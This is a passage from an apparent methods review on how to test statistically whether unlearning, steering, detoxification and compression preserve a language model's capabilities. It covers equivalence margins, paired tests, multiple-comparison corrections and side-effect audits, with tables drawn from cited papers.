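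| Unmodified model's score | Share of above-chance score that a 2-point margin allows the model to lose | Margin of one tenth of above-chance score | Questions needed for that margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 67% | 0.3 points | 96,000 |
| 30% | 40% | 0.5 points | 35,000 |
| 35% | 20% | 1.0 point | 8,700 |
| 45% | 10% | 2.0 points | 2,200 |
| 65% | 5% | 4.0 points | 540 |

The 28% model needs about 180 times as many questions as the 65% model to support the same proportional claim, which is nearly seven times as many as MMLU contains. Churn near chance could be well above 14%, which would raise the requirement further. Even with every MMLU question, a one-tenth margin is practical only for models that score at least about 33%.

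Singh emphasises that churn, not difficulty or headroom, determines how many questions a benchmark needs, which is true when the margin is a fixed number of points. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is harder than MMLU but needs fewer questions at a 2-point margin (749), because its median churn is only 4.8%. The order reverses if the margin is one-tenth of the score above chance. The median unmodified score in Singh's data was 49.2% on MMLU and 37.3% on GPQA, so the margin would be 2.4 points on MMLU and 1.2 on GPQA. MMLU would then need about 1,500 questions and GPQA about 2,000.

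When a model scores near chance, the researcher has to use a different measure. On LAMBADA, where guessing scores near zero, the 160-million-parameter Pythia model scores 32.8%, so a margin of one tenth of its score is 3.3 points. Testing whether the loss is smaller than that takes about 800 passages if exactly one of the two models is correct on 14% of them, or about 2,500 if the models' results are independent. LAMBADA has 5,153 passages, which is enough in either case.

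The same test works for loss on held-out text or any other average of paired scores, according to Singh, who hasn't validated this extension. The variance of the paired differences replaces churn, and the margin is in the measure's own units. If the change in loss varied between passages with a standard deviation of 0.10 and the margin were 0.02, the formula would require 6.18 × 0.10² / 0.02², or about 155 passages. The 0.02 is hard to justify because few people know what a change in loss of that size means in use. Comparing it with the effect of a known cut in training compute, or with a mild rung of a damage ladder, makes it easier to interpret.

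### Sixteen claims without a margin

Singh audited published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original to find out how often researchers declare a margin. The claims came from papers introducing compression methods, official model cards and software vendors' documentation. Singh set the search rules in advance and found 17 claims, 16 of which met those rules.

None of the 16 declared a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible" or "matches". The other six gave a number, but it was always a result, such as the percentage of accuracy recovered. None released per-question results for the tasks in its claim, though three released them for other tasks. Outsiders therefore can't check any of the 16 with a paired test.

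Five of the audited claims lacked the information needed for a calculation. For the other 11, Singh supplied a 2-point margin and estimated churn from similar models. Ten of those evaluations used enough questions across the plausible range of churn. The eleventh, from the paper that introduced the GPTQ compression method, used 1,838 questions when an estimated 2,010 were needed, though 1,838 would have been enough if churn were slightly lower. The audit doesn't show that the claims were wrong or that most of the evaluations were too small. But these are large benchmarks run on models that mostly score well above chance, so the result isn't evidence that preservation tables for GPT-2 Small use enough questions.

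Singh's count of claims that were too small depended on the choice of margin. The count rose from one to four when the audit treated each paper's largest reported difference as its margin. Singh later withdrew that reading because a measured result is not a limit that anyone had agreed to, and the count returned to one.

Sixteen claims about compression can't establish how common the problem is in safety research. But the reporting standard that Singh proposes carries over directly:

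- declare a margin;
- run the paired equivalence test at that margin;
- report churn next to the net change in accuracy;
- state how many questions the evaluation used and how many it needed;
- release the result for every question.

The results in the last item take up only a few megabytes for a few thousand questions. For small models, the list should also include the unmodified model's score, reported beside the chance level and the constant-answer score. Otherwise, a paper could follow all five items with a 2-point margin and a 26.5% baseline, and still report that harm was within the margin when the intervention had ruined the model.

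### An unlearning table with intervals of very different widths

Tang and Khanna conclude that capability is preserved because every difference in their table is within 1.2 standard errors. This rule is easiest to satisfy on the smallest tests, which have the largest standard errors. A fall of more than 0.7 points on MMLU would have broken the rule, but the score on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, could have fallen by 6.5 points and still satisfied it.

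The observed change on HumanEval was −3.7 points, with a 95% interval from about −14 to +7. The next table converts six of the reported results into the largest loss that a one-sided 5% test can't rule out, which is the figure that matters for non-inferiority.

| Test | Change in score | Largest loss not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | +0.6 | 0.5 |
| MMLU | +0.3 | 0.6 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | +1.0 | 2 |
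| MBPP (short programs) | −0.6 | 6 |
| IFEval (following instructions), lenient scoring | −2.0 | 7 |
| HumanEval | −3.7 | 13 |

The evidence is excellent for MMLU, where the model was 34 points above chance and can't have lost much more than half a point. It is weak for programming, since a loss of 13 points on HumanEval would be more than a quarter of the starting score of 45.1%. Tang and Khanna point out the HumanEval decline. They hold gains to the same standard as losses, so they don't claim an improvement either. A separate verdict for each test would have described these results better than a single verdict for all.

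The comparison also can't show that the original model's abilities were "preserved", because the table doesn't include that model. Both models in the table had already been through unlearning with a method called SimNPO, one with Tang and Khanna's extra training term and one without. Comparing them can show only that the extra term does little further harm.

### A "minimal" loss in a detoxification paper

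Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, reduce toxicity by steering selected attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. To check for side effects, they tested four models on GSM8K, a good choice because guessing scores almost nothing and all four models started at 46% or higher. With 18 heads steered, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 51.4% to 48.4%, which they call "a minimal decrease" without giving an interval or a margin.

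If the evaluation used the standard set of 1,319 problems, the unpaired 90% interval for the drop runs from −0.2 to 6.2 points. Taken alone, this result is compatible with anything from almost no loss to a loss of an eighth of the model's score. But all 24 steered versions in the full table scored below their unmodified models, and in all 12 pairs that differ only in steering strength, the stronger setting scored lower. Noise would be very unlikely to produce this pattern, so the loss is almost certainly real.

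The 18-head setting is also not the one behind the paper's main toxicity results for Llama, which come from steering 36 heads. These are the GSM8K results at each model's main setting, with the same assumption about the number of problems:

| Model | Unmodified | Steered | Share of score lost | Largest loss not ruled out (unpaired) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 51.4 | 46.7 | 9% | 7.9 points |
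| Qwen-7B | 75.0 | 71.5 | 5% | 6.3 points |
| Mistral-7B | 64.3 | 59.7 | 7% | 7.7 points |
| Vicuna-7B | 46.0 | 40.5 | 12% | 8.7 points |

Wang and colleagues describe the loss at their best settings as consistently low, with a drop of less than 5 points for most models, which is accurate for three of the four. But they use 5 points to describe the results, and if it had been the declared margin, none of the four models would have passed without pairing. Pairing might have let Qwen pass, but not Vicuna, whose observed drop was already more than 5 points. A fairer summary would be that these models lost roughly 5% to 12% of their arithmetic score to detoxification, which some users would gladly accept.

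### Intervals that admit their own limits

The most candid reporting among the three tables comes from outside safety research. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) edited small parts of four Gemma 4 models to stop them repeating themselves when writing long lists. They tested the edited models on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and BoolQ, none of which they had used to choose the edits, with 500 questions per test. They published the change and a 95% interval for each of the 12 comparisons. Every interval included zero, and they write that the runs "show no measurable shift but have limited precision".

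The data support that sentence but not a much stronger one. The largest loss within any of the intervals was 8.4 points, on BoolQ for the smallest model, E2B, whose score changed by −3.4 points (interval −8.4 to +1.6). E2B started roughly 19 points above the constant-answer score, so a loss of 8.4 would be nearly half of that. On WinoGrande, E2B started only 6.8 points above chance, and the interval included a loss of 5.7.

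None of the 12 results would pass a two-sided equivalence test with a 2-point margin. Two would pass a non-inferiority test, both on BoolQ and both in models whose scores had risen. As Lazaridis and colleagues acknowledge, the intervals are wider than paired ones would be because they treat the two models' errors as independent.

The paper's introduction says that the edits can remove loops "while preserving broader model performance", a stronger claim than the intervals support. On new list-writing prompts, the edited E2B covered 69.5% of the correct items, down from 79.5%, and more often ran out of space before finishing. The paper reports this as a trade-off, but a reader who saw only the three benchmarks would have missed it.

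### Testing many benchmarks at once

If an intervention had no effect on any of 12 benchmarks, and each benchmark had an independent test with a 5% false positive rate, at least one test would show a significant change 46% of the time. The standard remedy is to require stronger evidence from each test. Holm's method sorts the k p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

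Chandrahas applied Holm's method to the published MMLU scores of nine models, which make 36 pairs. After the correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. These three gaps were 0.8 to 1.3 points, and all would have been significant without the correction.

Correcting for multiple comparisons adds useful caution when ranking models. In a table meant to show that an intervention preserved capabilities, the same correction favours the researcher's claim because it makes harm harder to establish. "No significant regressions after correction" is therefore weaker evidence that the intervention did no harm than it sounds, and it gets weaker as more benchmarks are added.

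Equivalence tests behave differently, and the right correction depends on the claim:

- **Every benchmark is within its margin.** All the tests must pass, and none needs a correction. If even one benchmark had truly lost more than its margin, that test alone would block the claim at least 95% of the time.
- **Some benchmarks are within their margins.** A researcher who runs 12 tests and lists the ones that passed does need a correction. If all 12 had lost exactly the margin, at least one would still pass 46% of the time. Holm's method, applied to the p-values of the equivalence tests, controls this.

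The first claim is stronger, but it requires more questions. With 80% power on each of 12 separate benchmarks, a harmless intervention would pass all of them only 7% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% requires about 98% power on each benchmark, which takes slightly more than twice as many questions. This is a good reason to declare a few informative benchmarks as the basis of the claim and report the rest as background.

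Trying many versions of an intervention creates the same problem as trying many benchmarks. If a researcher tests 24 steering settings and publishes the one that passed, its score is probably inflated by luck. The researcher can avoid this by choosing the setting on one set of questions and running the equivalence test on another, much as Lazaridis and colleagues did by keeping three benchmarks out of their search.

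## Looking for damage where the intervention is most likely to cause it

A model can pass an equivalence test on every declared benchmark and still have lost an ability that those benchmarks barely cover. If unlearning dangerous virology cut a model's accuracy in ordinary virology by 40 points and did no other harm, its average over MMLU's 57 subjects would fall by only about 0.7 points (40/57). How an intervention works gives some idea of where it will do harm, so a preservation check should include tests there.

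### Eleven side effects of steering

A steering vector usually changes the activations for everything the model reads or writes, so damage could appear almost anywhere. SteerScope, a test suite that Yang and colleagues published in October 2026, therefore measures eleven side effects. Three cover writing and following instructions: fluency, relevance to the prompt, and IFEval. Three test ability: MMLU, SuperGLUE (language understanding), and the easiest problems in the mathematics benchmark MATH. The other five are TruthfulQA, two measures of social bias, the rate of unsafe replies to harmful requests, and the rate of refusals of harmless ones.

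Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods on the instruction-tuned 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, steering towards up to 500 concepts. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each response expressed the concept, from 0 to 2. They assessed side effects on eleven measures, expressing each loss as a share of the measure's full range and then averaging the shares. The baseline was a prompt telling the model to include the concept.

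No activation steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than this prompt without also doing more harm on average. A-PSR, a trained method that varies steering strength from token to token, raised the concept rating by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger. Its average side effects were 0.11 and 0.12, equivalent to losing 11% and 12% of the range on every measure.

The result hardly depends on weighting the eleven measures equally. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights and checked whether any method beat prompting on both concept expression and side effects. When all sets of weights were equally likely, more than 99.8% of draws had no such method for either model. When most of the weight fell on a few measures, that share was 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger.

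The average can still understate damage to a weak model, because it divides each loss by the measure's full range instead of the model's above-chance score. A model that starts at 35% on MMLU can lose only 10 points before it reaches chance, and that loss would add less than 0.01 to the average. Gibberish could even improve the average, since it is neither an unsafe reply nor a refusal. Yang and colleagues suspect a floor effect in their own results, because the measures ranked the methods more consistently on the 9-billion-parameter model than on the smaller one. They suggest that the smaller model failed too many questions for shared damage to show.

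Testing only in English would also have missed some of the harm. Yang and colleagues compared responses to the same instructions in English and in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. These are some of the results for the smaller model, with all figures on the 0-to-2 scale:

| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Fluency loss, English | Fluency loss, other languages |
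|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| HyperSteer (a second network generates the vector) | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Difference of means (the standard method) | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

The standard method worked as well in the other languages as in English but harmed fluency more than twice as much. Of the 13 methods with a large enough effect to compare, 11 reduced relevance more and 9 reduced fluency more outside English.

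The suite compares methods, so it is less useful for approving a particular vector. Each concept gets only 20 MMLU questions, which gives a standard error of about 11 points for a model that scores 50%. Someone who plans to deploy a single vector needs a full-sized test of that vector.

Most of the suite is too hard for a model like GPT-2 Small, which scores near chance on multiple-choice questions and was not trained to follow instructions. Fluency can still be measured, and GPT-2 Small's fluency collapsed under strong steering. The evaluator can rate the fluency of such a model's continuations, test it on LAMBADA, and measure its loss on held-out text.

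### Forecasting which behaviours will change

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, from August 2026, looks for side effects on behaviours such as concision, initiative and admitting uncertainty. Its researchers listed 67 behaviours and tested three models, with 4, 7 and 12 billion parameters. They found vectors that reliably steered 47 to 52 of the behaviours, depending on the model. They varied each vector's strength within a range that kept the text intact, and another model rated every response on all 67 behaviours.

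Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per vector. The median size was 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. Some behaviours affected each other in opposite directions. Steering the smallest model towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

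This is why checking the similarity of two vectors works badly. Similarity is the same in both directions, so it yields the same prediction for both effects. A vector's low similarity to the model's refusal direction was no evidence that the vector would not affect refusals.

The researchers' alternative uses only text from the unmodified model. For each behaviour, they trained a linear probe r on activations at a layer after the steered one to estimate how strongly a text shows that behaviour. They also fitted a matrix W that predicts those later activations from the activations at the steered layer. For a steering vector v, the forecast is the dot product of Wv and r. A positive value means steering should strengthen the behaviour.

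For the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, while always guessing the more common direction was right 50% to 58% of the time. The method was worse at predicting size. Knowing which behaviours tend to change under any steering was a better way to identify the largest effects. The forecasts are good enough for choosing what to test first, but not for replacing the tests.

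Test prompts also need to give the behaviour a chance to appear. A request like "Book me a flight" is more likely to make a model ask for details than an arithmetic problem is. If the unmodified model never asks questions on the test prompts, steering can't make it ask fewer, which is another kind of floor effect. The researchers used 96 prompts from six settings, including coding, emotional support, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests.

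The ratings concern how a model behaves, so they don't show whether it still knows facts. They also suit models that can act as assistants, which GPT-2 Small can't. For a model of that size, a practical substitute is to measure the change in loss and KL divergence separately on code, dialogue, fiction and encyclopedia text, then read samples of the kind with the largest change.

### Interventions that act only on some inputs

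Some interventions switch on only when the model's activations cross a threshold. If that never happens during a benchmark, the model behaves exactly like the unmodified one and its score can't change. Feature ablation in Goyal and colleagues' study comes close to this case. A toxicity feature is nearly always zero already, so setting it to zero would change very little on school science questions.

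The average loss is the share of inputs that trigger the intervention multiplied by the loss on those inputs. If 1% of inputs trigger it and accuracy on them falls by 30 points, the benchmark falls by 0.3 points. An evaluator therefore needs to know how often ordinary text triggers the intervention and how well the model performs on that text. For detoxification, suitable test inputs include court transcripts, novels with swearing, and questions about sexual health or the history of a slur.

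A threshold can also fail in the opposite way, by triggering on text that needs no correction. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, steered Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty when its instructions told it to conceal a mistake, and towards compassion when they told it to be dismissive. They trained a classifier to separate the activations of good and bad responses. It gives a direction and a boundary m on that direction, and a token's position ρ is its projection onto the direction. They compared three methods:

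- Uniform steering adds the same vector to every token.
- The target method acts only if ρ is below m, and moves the token to a fixed point well inside the good side.
- The mirror method also acts only below m, but moves the token by 2α(m − ρ), so a token just below the boundary hardly moves.

These are the MMLU scores at each method's chosen strength:

| Method | Honesty steering | Compassion steering |
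|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 82.2 | 82.2 |
| Uniform | about 69 | about 75 |
| Target | 65.8 | 78.3 |
| Mirror | 78.9 | 82.1 |

Honesty steering with the target method lowered the model's score by 16.4 points, or 29% of its margin above chance. Herbster and colleagues traced the loss to neutral tokens, including those from exam questions, which fell near or below the honesty boundary. The classifier had learned to separate honest answers from dishonest ones, and nothing in its training would have placed exam questions on the honest side.

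An example with invented positions shows why the mirror method did less harm. Suppose the boundary is at 0, the target is at 8, and a neutral token is at −0.1. The target method moves the token by 8.1. The mirror method with α = 4, the strength used for honesty, moves it by 2 × 4 × 0.1 = 0.8.

According to the paper's abstract, both threshold methods preserve general capabilities better than uniform steering, but in steering Llama towards honesty, the target method lowered its MMLU score more than uniform steering did. Steering the two impostors in a social deduction game towards honesty raised their opponents' win rate from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the mirror method. Herbster and colleagues attribute this to honesty on the grounds that the methods cause no measurable capability loss. That explanation is reasonable for the mirror method, but given the target method's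 MMLU loss, the impostors steered with it may also have played worse.

On Qwen3.6-27B, the target method preserved capability under honesty steering, so a safe result on one model doesn't carry over to another.

MMLU could have missed the same oversteering in a small model that scores near chance. But counting how many tokens of ordinary text fall below the boundary does not depend on the model's ability. If the count is high, the next step is to compare the loss on those passages with steering on and off.

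### Knowledge close to what was unlearned

Unlearning tends to do more damage near its target, as Su and colleagues found with Wikipedia topics. A neighbour test therefore measures harmless knowledge that resembles what the researchers removed. For dangerous virology, the test needs separate scores for close neighbours (vaccines and the immune system), more distant ones (genetics and chemistry), and a remote comparison such as history.

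Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, built a benchmark for removing all biology knowledge from a model. They used Wikipedia articles on biology as the forget set and measured forgetting on ten MMLU subjects, including virology and nutrition. They measured retained capability on the other 47 subjects, MT-Bench conversations and perplexity on web text. They tested two unlearning methods, LLMU and RMU, on Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. LLMU combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on the retain set. RMU pushes the activations on forget texts towards a random vector, with a similar penalty.

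This benchmark doesn't test close neighbours separately. The model is supposed to forget all ten biology subjects, and the closest of the other 47, such as chemistry and psychology, are reported only as part of the average over those 47. Reporting their scores separately would test close neighbours without new data.

When the researchers removed only hazardous knowledge, ordinary biology was the subject closest to what they removed. In this test, LLMU cut Llama's MMLU accuracy from 65.1% to 51.2%, a fall of 13.9 points. Llama had averaged 69.6% on the ten biology subjects, so scoring zero on all of them would have lowered the overall average by only 69.6 × 10/57, or 12.2 points. The damage must therefore have spread beyond biology, possibly to computing, because the forget set also covered cyberattacks.

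Perplexity revealed far worse damage in one of the biology models. Zephyr's perplexity was 7.90 before unlearning, 10.3 after RMU and about 2 billion after LLMU. A model that gave every token in Zephyr's 32,000-token vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity of only 32,000. Doshi and Stickland had searched for versions that scored above 50% on MMLU and above 5 out of 10 on MT-Bench, so those two scores were bound to look acceptable. They did not select for perplexity, so it was a more independent check.

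### Removing Perl without harming Python and Bash

Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tested for damage to neighbouring capabilities in models from 67 million to 8 billion parameters. In the main experiments, they tried to remove Qwen3-8B's ability to write Perl while keeping its ability to write Python and Bash. They allowed the share of working programs to fall by less than 10 points in each of the other two languages, and the loss on general text to rise by less than 0.05 nats per token.

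When RMU was applied to one layer, all five runs removed about half of the Perl ability while staying within these limits. When it was applied to more layers, at most two runs out of five did so. In one run that edited all 36 layers, the share of Perl problems solved dropped from 45.5% to 11.4% in six training steps, which left little room to stop at the right moment. The edits also differed in position and strength, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of layers.

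Bash was often the first neighbour to be damaged. Three of a further five runs that edited every layer exceeded the Bash limit before reaching the Perl target. Proud and Fram then added Bash programs to the retain set alongside Python, and all five new runs exceeded the Bash limit first. The two sets of runs are not a controlled comparison, but they give no evidence that including a neighbour in the retain set makes it safe to skip testing it.

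Facts were also hard to remove from the smaller models without causing other damage. In a 67-million-parameter model, Proud and Fram tried to delete the weight components behind each of 34 facts, using six settings. Weak edits left the facts in place, and stronger ones harmed performance on neighbouring facts or general text. In the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, a similar method lowered accuracy on the targeted film facts from 90% to between 66% and 70% before it harmed accuracy on other film facts.

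Evaluators can therefore give a neighbour test to a model with tens of millions of parameters, provided that the test uses facts the model knows. Choosing those facts requires care because some correct answers are lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows 100 of 1,000 four-option answers and guesses the rest. It gets 325 right, 225 of them by luck. If the evaluator keeps all 325 questions and an intervention changes only the guesses, accuracy on those questions drops from 100% to about 48%, even though the model has lost no knowledge. If guesses are independent across wordings, keeping only the facts that the model gets right under three different wordings would leave about 114, including the 100 it knows. The final score should come from a fourth wording.

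Writing programs is harder to test in this way, because a very small model may not produce any that work. Evaluators could instead measure the probability it gives to correct programs, but Proud and Fram found this a poor predictor of working code. In Qwen3-8B, the log-probability of correct Perl answers fell by about 0.25 nats per token under two unlearning methods. At that point, the model had lost 76% to 93% of its original Perl performance under RepNoise, but only 8% to 15% under NPO. If a small model can't write working code, its probabilities can show that its predictions of code changed, but they can't support a claim that it kept the ability to program.

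### Testing the weights that users will run

The model that researchers test during unlearning may differ from the one they release. Training often stores each weight in 32 bits, while released models commonly use a 16-bit format called bf16, which has fewer possible values. Near 0.0123, for example, these values are about 0.00006 apart. If unlearning changes a weight of that size by less than half this distance, saving it in bf16 restores the original value. In general, this rounding erases changes smaller than about 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight.

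In Proud and Fram's early Perl experiments, the probability of correct programs fell 2.3 to 7.2 times less in the saved bf16 copies than in the 32-bit models. The precision of the calculations also differed, so rounding of the stored weights may not explain the whole gap. A follow-up with four unlearning methods was inconclusive.

A gentle edit could remove the target knowledge from the 32-bit model, then mostly vanish when the weights are saved at lower precision. The released model would pass every preservation test because it would be almost identical to the unmodified model, but it would still have the target knowledge. Researchers therefore need to run both the unlearning and preservation tests on the released weights, with the software settings that users will have.

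Counting the rounded weights is not enough to tell whether an edit survived conversion to bf16. When Proud and Fram converted eight other fine-tuned models, 37% to 41% of the intended weight changes disappeared, but the number of harmful requests the models complied with changed by no more than 8 out of 200. For a small model, comparing the loss on the forget set, on neighbouring material and on general text before and after conversion will show whether the edit survived, without a benchmark.

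### Detoxification in other languages

Detoxification that works in English may do harm in other languages, which an English test set would miss. Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking mBad!*, fine-tuned four multilingual models on polite sentences in seven languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, German, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They trained on one language at a time, on small samples, or on all the languages together, and measured toxicity and perplexity.

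The benefit varied widely with the training language. For one 8-billion-parameter model, average toxicity across the tested languages started at 23.1. Training on Spanish lowered it by 10.4 points, while training on English raised it by 2.0 and training on Hindi by 9.6. Training on small samples worsened perplexity overall, as did training on all the languages together. Training on one language did better, and Beniwal and colleagues conclude that it minimally maintained the models' language ability.

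The perplexity evidence for that conclusion is limited. The neutral test set had only 100 sentences, drawn from the same collection as the training sentences, so the results may understate harm to other kinds of text. One of the highlighted improvements, for Hindi, was on toxic sentences, where a detoxified model's perplexity should rise.

Perplexity is still the right kind of measure for small multilingual models, which may score near chance on translated exams. Perplexity depends on how a model splits each language into tokens, so damage is better measured by the ratio of the modified model's perplexity to the original model's within each language. News or encyclopedia text in each language would make a better test than more sentences from the detoxification data.

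### Text by and about minority groups

Toxicity classifiers make systematic mistakes, and a model trained to score well on one can learn the same mistakes. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) found that classifiers were more likely to label tweets in African American English as toxic. Detoxification could therefore teach a model to avoid the dialect, or words such as "gay" and "Muslim", which often appear in abuse.

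*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) measured such damage with perplexity on non-toxic tweets. After detoxification with PPLM, perplexity rose 2.1-fold on tweets in White-aligned English (closer to the usage of white Americans) and 4.3-fold on tweets that mentioned minority identities. It also rose disproportionately on tweets in African American English. Stronger detoxification widened the gap between the two dialects, until perplexity on African American English was as much as 400 times that on White-aligned English.

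These results also suggest that PPLM was a serious omission from Gehman and colleagues' perplexity table. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* compared the loss of detoxified and standard models on the two kinds of tweets, and its results were consistent with detoxification having a greater effect on African American English.

To test whether detoxification harms a dialect more than standard English, an evaluator should compare how much the loss rises on each. A gap after detoxification is not enough to show harm, because the unmodified model usually has one too. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on DeepMind's Gopher models, reports higher perplexity on African American tweets at every model size, and the gap did not close as the models grew. If detoxification raises the loss from 3.5 to 4.0 nats per token on the dialect and from 3.0 to 3.1 on standard English, the extra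 harm to the dialect is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 nats per token.

Tweets from different groups also differ in topic, which could account for some of the gap. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) controls for topic by using each text in both African American and Standard American English. It splits the texts into a context and a continuation, then measures the continuation's perplexity for all four combinations of dialect. A model that treats the dialects alike should assign lower perplexity to a continuation when its dialect matches the context. The paper also tests which of the two continuations the model chooses when prompted.

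The 2026 paper audits dialect bias rather than harm from detoxification, but running its test before and after an intervention would measure that harm. The direct evidence of harm is from 2021, so it shows that the risk is real but not how large it is for current methods. If a small model chooses between the continuations at random or by position, the choice test can't detect damage. The perplexity version avoids this problem, as does measuring loss on harmless sentences that mention minority groups.

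The toxicity score needs the same scrutiny. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* reports that, after detoxification, automatic scores remained substantially higher for prompts in African American English, but human raters found similar levels of toxicity in both dialects. A researcher who trusted the classifier might strengthen detoxification to remove a difference that human raters didn't find, and further damage the model's performance on the dialect.
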